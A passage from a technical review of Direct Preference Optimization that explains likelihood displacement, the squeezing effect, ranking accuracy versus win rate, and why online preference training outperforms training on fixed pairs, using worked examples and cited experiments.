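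The effect of a training step can also carry over to other responses in unwanted ways. In supervised fine-tuning, training on a set of questions and answers made the answers more likely as replies to the wrong questions in the set. Training on one text by ChatGPT also strongly affected the probability of its other texts, whatever their topics. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be due to phrases ChatGPT uses often. If so, a dataset in which one strong model wrote all the chosen responses may teach the policy that model's style more readily than whatever made the responses better.

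The four-response example also leaves out the order of tokens. The model predicts the first token of any response from the prompt alone, and it makes this same prediction whenever it answers that prompt, so training on the opening words of a borrowed response affects its behaviour directly. Once the borrowed text departs from anything the model would write, training changes predictions in contexts the model rarely reaches. Those changes affect its behaviour only to the extent that they generalise to other contexts.

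### Different policies with the same loss

Adding the same amount to both log-probabilities of a pair doesn't change the DPO loss. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination. In the four-response example, C is initially 9 times as likely as D. Each of the three trained policies below makes C 90 times as likely as D, so with $\beta = 0.1$ they all have the same loss on the borrowed pair.

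| Policy | A | B | C (chosen) | D (rejected) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Mostly C | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Mostly A | 0.90 | 0.09909 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0.58 |
| Mostly B | 0.09909 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0.58 |

In the last two policies, the chosen response is ten times less likely than before training. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem geometrically. Each pair gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities, so the solutions form a line that runs to the point where both probabilities are zero.

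The problem gets worse when each pair has a single label. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model assigns it an infinitely higher reward, and the loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that some policies with the lowest possible loss give almost no probability to the chosen responses and nearly all of it to responses that are not in the dataset. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that training a real language model tends toward low probabilities for rejected responses, whatever happens to the probabilities of the chosen ones.

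*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that a policy that minimises the DPO loss has the right proportions between the probabilities of responses that the data source can write. As in the counterexample about coverage, the loss does not determine the total probability of these responses, and more data from the same source would not determine it either. Song and colleagues add that the implicit reward can be accurate on average over the reference model's responses while the trained policy makes some of them arbitrarily unlikely.

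Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the responses that DPO leaves out. They show that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises the log-probabilities of responses that tend to win and lowers those of responses that tend to lose. The second penalises differences between implicit rewards and needs no labels. If the second term covered every possible response, the best policy, where one exists, would multiply the probability of every unlabelled response by the same factor, with a larger factor for winners and a smaller one for losers. Standard DPO computes the second term only on the labelled pairs, so it doesn't constrain the probabilities of the other responses.

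### Why chosen responses can become less likely

Many policies share a low loss, so the model's internal structure determines which one it moves toward in training. Researchers have often seen the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall, with the rejected ones falling faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the chosen responses' probability likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as paraphrases of the chosen one, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones.

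Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of size $\delta$ changes the log-probability of the chosen response by

$$\delta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big),$$

so the chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product of the two gradients is larger than the squared length of its own. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. With independent logits, the expression in brackets is $1 - p_w + p_l$, which is never negative. A step on a single pair can therefore cause displacement only if the two responses share parameters.

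Razin and colleagues show that this happens even with one prompt and one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, to which the model replied with a single word such as "Yes" or "No". After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen words, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly selected prompt and repeated this for ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained. Training on words with opposite meanings also lowered the probability of the chosen word, but that probability moved mostly to variants of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case.

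The cause is how a language model computes its logits. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector and has a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden vector along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the difference may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

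Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the first for negation and the second for some unrelated property. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (2, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, −1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −2), which has no negation component. Moving the hidden vector by $\delta$ times this difference leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by $4\delta$ and raises that of "Yes" by $2\delta$. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, their log-probabilities would change by $-0.1\delta$, $-4.1\delta$ and $+1.9\delta$. The loss falls because "No" becomes more probable relative to "Never", but only "Yes" becomes more probable overall. Real training also changes the token vectors, which favours the chosen token, so displacement occurs only when the effect of moving the hidden vector outweighs the effect of changing the token vectors.

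For longer responses, the hidden vectors along the two texts matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes along the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same for the rejected one. The formula mirrors the condition for gradient entanglement, and a high score predicts more displacement. To derive it, they treat hidden vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, and they set a number of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, to one.

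Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well. For each of three models, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five sets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each set. The higher a set's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden vectors predicted displacement. The score may work partly because it reflects length. Nearly all inner products between hidden vectors are positive, so a longer rejected response raises the score.

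CHES measures how similar two responses are in the model's representation, not how unlikely they are, so using self-generated pairs does not prevent displacement. Such pairs may even be more prone to it, because a policy often gives much the same answer twice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did so in an experiment where training on self-generated pairs made it refuse fewer harmful requests. In the single-token experiments, too, the chosen words were already likely under the model.

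### Pushing down an already unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland describe a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, which does depend on how unlikely a response is. It comes from the part of the training step that lowers the probability of the rejected response.

When gradient descent lowers a response's log-probability, it lowers that response's logit and raises the logit of each other response in proportion to the other response's own probability. The logits of likely responses therefore rise more than those of unlikely ones. The table shows the effect of lowering the borrowed response D and, separately, the self-generated response B in the four-response example.

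| Response | Probability | Push D down | Push B down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.09δ | +0.48δ |
| B | 0.39 | −0.12δ | −0.73δ |
| C | 0.009 | −0.50δ | −0.11δ |
| D | 0.001 | −1.51δ | −0.12δ |

D already has almost no probability, but pushing it down still makes B less likely and A more likely. It also lowers the probability of C far more than pushing B down does. The policy becomes more concentrated on the responses that were already most likely, whether or not they are good.

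Ren and Sutherland prove part of this for a simple classifier with fixed features. When training pushes down a rejected label, that label always loses probability, and the most likely of the other labels always gains. They also find that the remaining labels tend to lose more when the distribution is already concentrated and the rejected label is unlikely. Both conditions often hold when a fine-tuned language model trains on borrowed responses.

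A and B kept their proportions in the earlier table for a full DPO step. The push on the chosen response lowers the other logits by exactly as much as the push on the rejected response raises them, so the squeezing cancels. In a language model, this cancellation is exact only while the two responses have the same preceding text. Once their wording diverges, the pushes apply in different contexts. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when these contexts are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction of the two pushes to future work.

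Their experiments fit this account. During DPO on pairs of responses the model had not written, nearly every response they tracked lost probability. To find out where that probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, whether or not it matched the actual token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so the model's predictions along the chosen text became much more concentrated. The sum is not the log-probability of any response the model would write, because each prediction was conditioned on the chosen text. Longer supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO makes the distribution more concentrated, and after it, the tracked responses lost probability faster during DPO.

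A better test is to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO training lowers their probability. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran the usual DPO. The model's predictions became less concentrated than with fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Before DPO, it won 47% of comparisons against the model fine-tuned only on chosen responses, according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The result supports the explanation, though fine-tuning on more varied responses may have helped for other reasons.

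According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends this work, squeezing helps explain why self-generated data often work better. Rejected responses that the policy wrote itself are fairly likely under that policy, so lowering their probability squeezes the other responses less.

Later studies have confirmed and refined the mechanism. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) again assume fixed features, but track all the probabilities instead of only the largest. They find that lowering a response's probability amplifies errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that takes the gradient at a slightly shifted point, can counteract this if the shift has the right sign. With GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method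 raised the probability of chosen responses and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. These models were small, and the theory has the same limits as the original.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process both images and text. It attributes squeezing to easy negatives, which are rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The DPO gradient gives such pairs less weight, but often still enough to keep pushing down the rejected response's probability. The paper treats the problem as a lack of control over this push, not as a flaw in preference training itself.

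Pushing rejected responses down can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO loss and examines how each contributes to the model's eventual behaviour. On data unlike the training set, this push worked against the eventual outcome early in training but helped to shape it later. The paper suggests that this may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. Removing the push could therefore lose some of the benefit of training on borrowed pairs.

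### Whether gradients vanish for borrowed responses

Some researchers make the stronger claim that DPO can hardly learn from borrowed responses at all. The claim comes from work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that are not there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P2-DPO* that if the reference model gives a chosen response a probability near zero, the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, goes to infinity, so the weight $\lambda$ goes to zero and the gradient vanishes.

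In this argument, the denominator shrinks while the numerator stays fixed. But at the start of training the two are equal, however small they are, so the implicit reward is zero and the pair has a weight of 1/2, like every other pair.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make the argument more carefully in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, which Zhang and colleagues cite for their definition of on-policy data. Yang and colleagues state that the weight is 1/2 before the first update. They argue that after that update, the implicit reward of the chosen response tends to become very large, and the weight falls close to zero while the response is still too unlikely for the model to generate.

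One step is normally too small to make a borrowed response's implicit reward rise sharply. With independent logits, a step raises the log-probability of the borrowed response C by $0.992\delta$, only slightly more than the $0.79\delta$ that A gains from a step on the self-generated pair. In a real model, surprising tokens have larger gradients, so the log-probability of a borrowed response can change faster. But in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the chosen responses gained little probability at first and then lost it, so their implicit rewards did not rise sharply.

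Over many steps, the weight can vanish as Yang and colleagues describe. Suppose the borrowed response starts at −200, the policy's own responses average −60, and the rejected response stays where it is. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gain of 30 nats gives the chosen response an implicit reward of 3 and cuts the weight to 0.05. The response is then $e^{30}$ times as likely as before but still 110 nats below the policy's usual level, and training on the pair has almost stopped. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weight would still be 0.20 even if the response rose to −60. So the claim holds late in training, when $\beta$ times the remaining gap is large.

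The weight can also become small without any gain for the chosen response. If the log-probability of the rejected response falls by 30 nats and that of the chosen one does not change, the weight is again 0.05. Guo and colleagues point out that the loss then does very little to restore a chosen response that has lost probability during training. This can happen with self-generated pairs too, but raising or lowering the probability of a response that the policy often writes changes the policy's behaviour long before the weight becomes this small.

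Both vision-language papers also argue from the KL penalty that if the reference model gives a response a probability near zero, any policy that writes it must have an infinite divergence. But language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, and the penalty for very small probabilities is finite. A policy that writes the response at −200 one time in a hundred has a divergence of only about 1.9 nats. If it writes the response half the time, the divergence is about 99 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would do this only if the response led the alternatives by about 20 in reward, so that it lost to them only about once in 500 million comparisons. The argument therefore shows that DPO's objective discourages a policy from adopting a very unlikely text word for word, but not that the policy cannot learn from that text to write better responses of its own.

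Yang and colleagues find that DPO works much better if the model is first fine-tuned on the corrected responses. This fits their theory that vanishing gradients were the problem, but it is weak evidence for it because the fine-tuning also teaches the model those responses directly.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, try to prove that the most likely false token stays ahead after training on borrowed data. They consider a model with fixed features that learns to imitate one target token, and claim that the gap between the false token and any correct token other than the target never shrinks. But the final step of the proof drops a minus sign, and their equations imply the opposite. In the four-response example, imitating C narrows the gap between A and B. A weaker claim still holds, because A never falls behind B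 if the steps are small enough. The proof does not cover the target token, which training raises, or the push on rejected responses.

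## Why ranking fixed pairs well does not mean writing well

Although DPO raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that preference-tuned models often rank preference pairs about as accurately as random guessing. A Google DeepMind team found the same year that the policies best at telling good fixed responses from bad ones did not write the best responses.

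### Ranking accuracy of open models

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 random examples from each. They computed accuracy from both the probability of the whole response and the average log-probability per token, which removes the penalty on long responses. The preference-tuned models scored below 60% on most datasets. The table shows some results on test pairs from HH-RLHF, where guessing would score 50%.

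| Model | Per-token average | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 52.0% | 46.2% |
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 51.4% | 46.1% |

Preference training changed these scores by at most 1.4 points. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, came within about two points of Llama 2 7B Chat, which writes far better. Scores were high on only one dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, and preference training contributed little to those high scores. On the per-token measure, GPT-2 scored 82% on that dataset, and Zephyr scored 94% before DPO and 95% after.

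Some of the shortfall on HH-RLHF must come from the labels. People often disagree about these pairs, so no model could come close to 100% on new ones. To find out how much accuracy is missing, we need to know how well a perfectly trained policy would do.

### The accuracy that perfect training would give

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds of the human preference. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response, the ideal policy from the derivation of DPO therefore satisfies

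$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy ranks the pair correctly when this ratio is above one. Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs in a dataset that it ranks correctly the idealised ranking accuracy. If three out of four people prefer the chosen response and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about $e^{11}$. The ideal policy then ranks the pair correctly unless the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability more than 11 nats higher than the chosen one. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 3, and a gap of 1.1 nats is enough to keep the ranking wrong.

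The formula requires the share of people who prefer each response, but most datasets record only one label per pair. Chen and colleagues therefore used the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and responses with four human ratings per pair. They assumed a tiny amount of dissent where all four raters agreed, to avoid dividing by zero. They also tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, because developers do not always publish the value they used. The table compares actual accuracy with the lowest, median and highest ideal accuracy across these values.

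| Model | Actual, per-token average | Ideal (low / median / high) | Actual, whole response | Ideal (low / median / high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% |

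The models score 19 to 59 points below the median ideal. This comparison is harsh, because the ideal policy is trained on these pairs and on the true share of people who prefer each response. The four models were apparently trained on other data, usually with one label per pair. The gap therefore combines a failure to fit the training pairs with a failure to generalise to new ones.

### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking

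To study only how well DPO fits its training pairs, Chen and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the pairs. The loss fell steadily, but when validation loss reached its lowest point, where developers would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margin on pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

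The cause is the role of the reference model in the loss. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once it has made up this whole difference, so the chosen response's implicit reward must exceed the rejected one's by at least $\beta c$. In terms of the loss, the condition is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

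With $\beta = 0.1$, every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. The next table shows how far the loss must fall before the ranking becomes correct, and the weight $\lambda$ that the DPO gradient gives the pair at that point.

| Reference model's lead for the rejected response | Loss needed | Gradient weight by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

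When the reference model favors the rejected response by 50 nats, the loss has to fall to about a hundredth of its starting value before the policy ranks the pair correctly, and by then training on the pair has almost stopped. The related method IPO (identity preference optimization) has a similar problem because it trains the policy to raise the log-odds of the preferred response by a fixed amount. If the reference model favors the rejected response by more than that, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly even when it raises the log-odds by exactly the target amount.

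A lead of 50 nats is not unusual. Length alone produces it if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and the extra tokens average 1 nat of surprise. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones. A low score on whole responses is therefore less worrying, because a policy can write good long answers even if none of them is more probable than some particular short answer. However, length cannot explain the low scores on the per-token measure.

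*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether training should focus on the pairs that the policy gets wrong. It multiplied the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks when the implicit rewards put a pair in the wrong order. On the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7% with FocalPO for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. Giving more weight to wrongly ordered pairs did worse than ordinary DPO. These results fit the finding that DPO gains little from such pairs, but they do not test it directly, because FocalPO orders responses by implicit reward, whereas Chen and colleagues order them by plain probability.

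### Two kinds of accuracy

Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It depends on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed since the start of training, while ranking accuracy depends on their current values. A pair can therefore be correct by either measure and incorrect by the other.

In the example that accompanied the DPO loss, the implicit rewards ended in the right order although the rejected response was still more probable. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −180 and the rejected one at −200, and training moves them to −190 and −195. The chosen response is still more probable, but its implicit reward is lower than that of the rejected one.

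Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so implicit-reward accuracy is meaningless, but the policy already has the reference model's ranking accuracy. DPO can therefore raise implicit-reward accuracy substantially while barely changing ranking accuracy. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, scores DPO models by implicit reward, so a model can do well on it and still have the low ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues report. Neither measure uses text that the policy writes.

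### How ranking accuracy and win rate come apart

Chen and colleagues next compared ranking accuracy with win rate. They saved versions of Pythia 2.8B at several points during DPO, used each version to answer 500 prompts from the training data, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with the reference model's.

Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting. A developer who tracked only the loss and the ranking accuracy would not have noticed that the model's writing was getting worse.

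The same thing happened when they changed the reference model's influence on the loss. They multiplied its term by a constant between 0, which removes the reference model, and 2, which doubles its influence. A smaller constant makes rankings easier to correct and lets the weights move further. With constants of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With smaller constants, the models that ranked pairs better tended to write worse.

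Chen and colleagues suspect that training a model too hard to separate the two responses damages the writing ability it acquired in pretraining. They did not test this explanation, and they leave predicting when the two measures will diverge to future work. All their training runs used the same dataset.

### The same loss on fixed and on fresh pairs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared two sources of training pairs using the same loss, IPO, which works with either. Offline training used pairs from a fixed dataset, while in online training the current policy wrote two new responses to each prompt at every step.

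The experiments covered four datasets: OpenAI's summaries of posts, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chatbot Arena. The team trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels and used it in place of human judges. This "golden" preference model relabelled every pair. Offline training used these new labels directly. For online training, the team trained a smaller preference model, with 770 million parameters, on the same new labels and used it to judge new responses. Both kinds of training therefore started from the same information about preferences. The policies also had 770 million parameters in most experiments, and all the models came from Google's T5X family.

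Tang and colleagues scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed, very strong opponent, with the golden model as the judge. They had trained this opponent online, also using the golden model as the judge. To compare methods fairly, they looked at the win rate each one reached at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

In both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks, with the largest advantage on summaries and helpfulness. The tuning favoured offline training, since the team tried many settings for it but only one for online training.

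Before preference training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on both responses in every fixed pair, so they treat the pairs as roughly equivalent to samples from the starting model. Training on fresh responses therefore worked better even than training on data close to the policy's own writing. Fixed responses from an unrelated author might do worse still, but this comparison did not test that.

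### Five explanations for the gap

**Coverage.** Online training uses many more distinct responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this explains its advantage, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run step by step. They then shuffled the pairs, which leaves the coverage unchanged. On most tasks, policies trained on the shuffled pairs did little better than those trained on the ordinary dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result. A little shuffling did not hurt performance, but shuffling beyond a certain point did.

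This result shows that the timing of responses in training matters, whereas the theory of coverage concerns only which responses a dataset contains. The pairs were the same, so the difference must have come from when the policy trained on them. In the shuffled data, the policy may train on a response thousands of steps before it could plausibly write it, or long after it has stopped writing anything similar.

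Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training does worse than online training because the fixed datasets contain too many mediocre responses. They generated new pairs with the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. The theory behind IPO predicts a policy better than the one that generated the data, but it assumes that policy has a real chance of producing every possible response.

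Another experiment used pairs whose two responses came from models of different strength. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from the online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairs from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. Both datasets contrast a weaker model with a stronger one, but only the first includes responses that the policy would write at the start of training. The original pairs, which also resemble the starting model's writing, did about as well as the first dataset, though the differences varied by task. Closeness to the policy therefore mattered more than either high quality or a strong contrast between the two responses.

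**Accuracy as a classifier.** The separate 770-million-parameter preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. This gap could explain why offline policies write worse, but among those policies, the more accurate classifiers did not tend to have higher win rates.

Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while online policies stayed at about 50% or below. The online policies still wrote better responses. Tang and colleagues measured implicit-reward accuracy, which compares each policy's probabilities with those of the starting model. Online training shifts probability toward the better of the responses the policy currently writes. Because the pairs change with the policy, it never has to become good at sorting a fixed set. An offline policy can separate the fixed responses without writing anything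 like them. In these runs, it did so partly by making the chosen responses less likely, an instance of likelihood displacement.

No policy did significantly better than chance at classifying pairs of its own responses. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, an ideal policy would classify these pairs perfectly, so all the trained policies were probably far from ideal.

**The form of the loss.** IPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of another, and this contrast might cause the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training kept its advantage on two of three tasks, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well. So with imitation, coverage can explain the gap, and the order of the data no longer matters much. This is possibly because lowering a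 response's probability is useful mainly while the policy might still write it, whereas a good response remains worth imitating. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

**Policy size.** Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, larger policies learned much more from the shuffled online data and came closer to the online result. The gap for the ordinary fixed data also shrank, but more slowly, and it is unclear whether it would ever close. All these policies are far smaller and less capable than current models, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions generally.

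### Why win rate is the natural measure

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a mathematical reason why ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge. They set two requirements for policy scores that depend only on preferences between responses.

The first requirement covers the simplest case, a single prompt for which the policy always writes one response and the baseline always writes another. Here the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's response. The second requirement covers mixtures. If a policy behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be the average of their scores, weighted 30 to 70. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

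Every policy is a mixture of policies that always write the same response. The simplest cases therefore determine all the others, and the score must have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{baseline}}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves its input unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the second requirement because it gives every pair in the dataset the same weight, however rarely the policy would write either response.

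The four-response example used earlier for the DPO gradient shows this. The policy initially writes mostly A and B, and it is trained on a pair in which C is chosen and D is rejected. Suppose people prefer A to a baseline's answer 60% of the time, B 40%, C 70% and D 20%. The three trained policies below all make C 90 times as likely as D.

| Policy | Ranks C above D | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
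| Before training | yes | 0.69 | 52% |
| Mostly C | yes | 0.58 | 68% |
| Mostly A | yes | 0.58 | 58% |
| Mostly B | yes | 0.58 | 42% |

All four policies rank this pair correctly, and the trained ones have the same loss, but one trained policy writes worse responses than the untrained one. The win rate depends almost entirely on how much probability each policy assigns to responses that are outside the pair or were rare before training.

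Training on fresh responses doesn't fully remove the problem. Zhang and Ranganath show that even when the policy writes new pairs throughout training, the DPO loss can improve while the win rate falls, because the loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict the labels, not how good the responses are. They recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

Despite the theorem, win rate is an incomplete measure of quality. It depends on the baseline, on $h$ and on the judge, and a judge who favours long answers will give long-winded models a high win rate. The argument also covers only what can be learned from preferences, so a model with a high win rate may still be wrong or unsafe in ways the judge overlooks.

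The best measure is also not necessarily the easiest one to train on. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations. RLHF, which optimises a form of win rate directly, did much worse than theory predicts. On HH-RLHF, its win rate over the starting model ranged from 54.6% to 70.5%, depending on $\beta$. When they replaced the learned reward model with the same judge that decided the win rates, the range dropped to between 42.0% and 55.1%. Across all the variants they tried, how well training optimised its objective was a better predictor of win rate than the choice of objective or judge.

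### What later studies confirm and change

The advantage of online training also holds for larger models. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compared online and offline training at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with two losses, and online training did better every time. With one of the losses, the 70-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate was 85.5% after online training and 81.0% after offline training. These online runs had access to the judge that had labelled the offline data. The paper cautions that if only human labels are available, developers have to train a reward model first, and online training is then not necessarily better.

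Wrong labels can also make a model write worse while barely changing how well it ranks pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a language model with DPO after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. When the share of swapped pairs rose from 10% to 30%, the model's win rate against one trained on correct labels fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, but its accuracy on correctly labelled pairs fell only slightly.

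The cause of the online advantage is less settled. In principle, fresh responses cannot add information about human preferences, because the preference model that judges them was trained only on the original pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that online and offline training have the same best solution if policies and reward models can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the optimum. They argue that online training does better in practice because, for many tasks, learning to judge a response is easier than learning to write one, so it helps to train the judge first and then search for a policy whose responses it rates highly. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead attributes the gap to weak regularisation, meaning that training on fixed pairs does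 not keep the policy close enough to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues report evidence that regularisation cannot be the whole explanation, though they do not rule out that it contributes.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested the role of a separate judge in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a preference model on relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF, starting from the same version of Pythia 2.8B as the policy. Their method, DP3O, then runs DPO on the fixed pairs but replaces each all-or-nothing label with a mixture of that label and the preference model's estimated probability. The policy writes no responses during training. They compared DP3O with ordinary DPO and with three rounds of DPO on pairs that the policy wrote and the preference model judged. Each figure is the average of two win rates, against the starting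 model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O on fixed pairs | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| DPO on self-generated pairs, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With correct labels, using the preference model's estimates alone closed about half of the gap between training on fixed pairs and training on self-generated pairs. This shows that comparisons of online and offline training don't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses, because online training usually also adds a separate judge. When almost half the labels were wrong, the judge was unreliable, and training on self-generated responses did far worse than training on fixed pairs because each round reinforced the judge's mistakes.

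A separate judge cannot fully explain the advantage of online training, however. In the shuffling experiment of Tang and colleagues, the offline runs used the same responses as the online run, with the same labels from the same preference model, but still did much worse on most tasks. At least for a contrastive loss and small policies, it also matters that the policy trains on each pair while it could still have written those responses.

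## What tests on fixed responses reveal about a model's own behaviour

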